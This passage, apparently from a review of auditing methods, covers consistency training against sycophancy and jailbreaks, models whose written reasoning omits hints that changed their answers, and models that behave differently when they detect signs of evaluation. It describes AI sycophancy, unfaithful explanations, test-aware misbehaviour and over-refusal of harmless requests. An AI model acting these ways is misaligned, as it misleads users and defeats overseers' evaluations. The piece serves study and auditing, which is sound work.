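Developers can use the same pairs to train a model to ignore a feature. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took ordinary questions and made a second version of each in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. Models often agree with the user in such cases, which researchers call sycophancy. The team compared two methods:

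- Bias-augmented consistency training records the model's answer to the ordinary question, then trains it to give the same answer when the hint is present.
- Activation consistency training penalizes the squared difference between the model's internal values for the two prompts, over the text that follows the hint.

Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in models ranging in size from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time before training and 64% after activation training. When Irpan and colleagues copied the internal values from the ordinary prompt into the run with the hint, the model avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time. Activation training therefore achieved less than half the improvement that copying the values did.

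When the same methods were applied to jailbreaks, training on answers reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. About 31 of the 1,068 attack prompts still succeeded, so the model doesn't ignore jailbreak text. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

Training on answers made the model's answers more consistent but its internal values for the two prompts less similar. An auditor who compared only the internal values would have concluded that the training had made the model less consistent.

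Consistency training can also spread bad behavior, because its target is whatever the model does without the hint. For this reason, Irpan and colleagues removed training examples with unsafe targets. *Position* cites a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built for the experiment.

Ignoring every hint isn't always desirable. A user who says "I think the answer is B" may be wrong, but the model should pay attention when a user points out an arithmetic mistake. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concludes that the training makes models follow hints less without teaching them which hints to follow. For certification, the developer should therefore specify which hints the model must ignore and test whether it still responds to the others.

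### What models report about hints

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is another output of the same network, and nothing in the network's design forces it to include everything that affected the answer. Asking the model whether a hint influenced it, or searching its reasoning for the hint, would be much easier, but neither can certify that the hint had no influence.

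Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025 gave language models the same prompts with and without a hint at the answer. Both teams found that models often changed their answer to the one in the hint without mentioning the hint. Such a change shows that the model depends on the hint, whatever its explanation says. A model's statement that it ignored something is therefore weak evidence, and a single pair of prompts that get different answers outweighs it.

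The opposite error is also possible, since a model can discuss a hint at length and give the answer it would have given anyway.

Auditors can apply a non-dependence test to a language model's written reasoning. *Compared to What?* describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If removing or corrupting a step leaves the final answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on that step, so the step can't explain it.

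### Signs of being evaluated

A developer who tests a model's safety before release assumes that it will behave the same way in use. This assumption can fail if the model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested, which might include an invented company name, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a mention of an evaluation.

A paired test can add or remove a sign that the model is being tested and compare the model's behavior, but the version without the sign may still look like a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 90% of the supposedly realistic tasks as tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of the full set. With 200 pairs, the auditor has a 13% chance of seeing no difference, and would then report an upper limit of about 1.5% for an effect whose true size is 10%.

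It is better to add the sign to requests from actual use, because the unedited half is then guaranteed to be realistic. This works well for questions that need only a text reply. If the task involves sending emails or changing files, the auditor usually has to simulate the email system or the files, and the simulation may contain signs of its own.

Consistency training could reduce the difference between a model's behavior in apparent tests and in realistic tasks. If the developer trains the model to behave in realistic tasks as it does in apparent tests, good behavior in tests can spread to real use. Training in the opposite direction could teach the model to misbehave in both.
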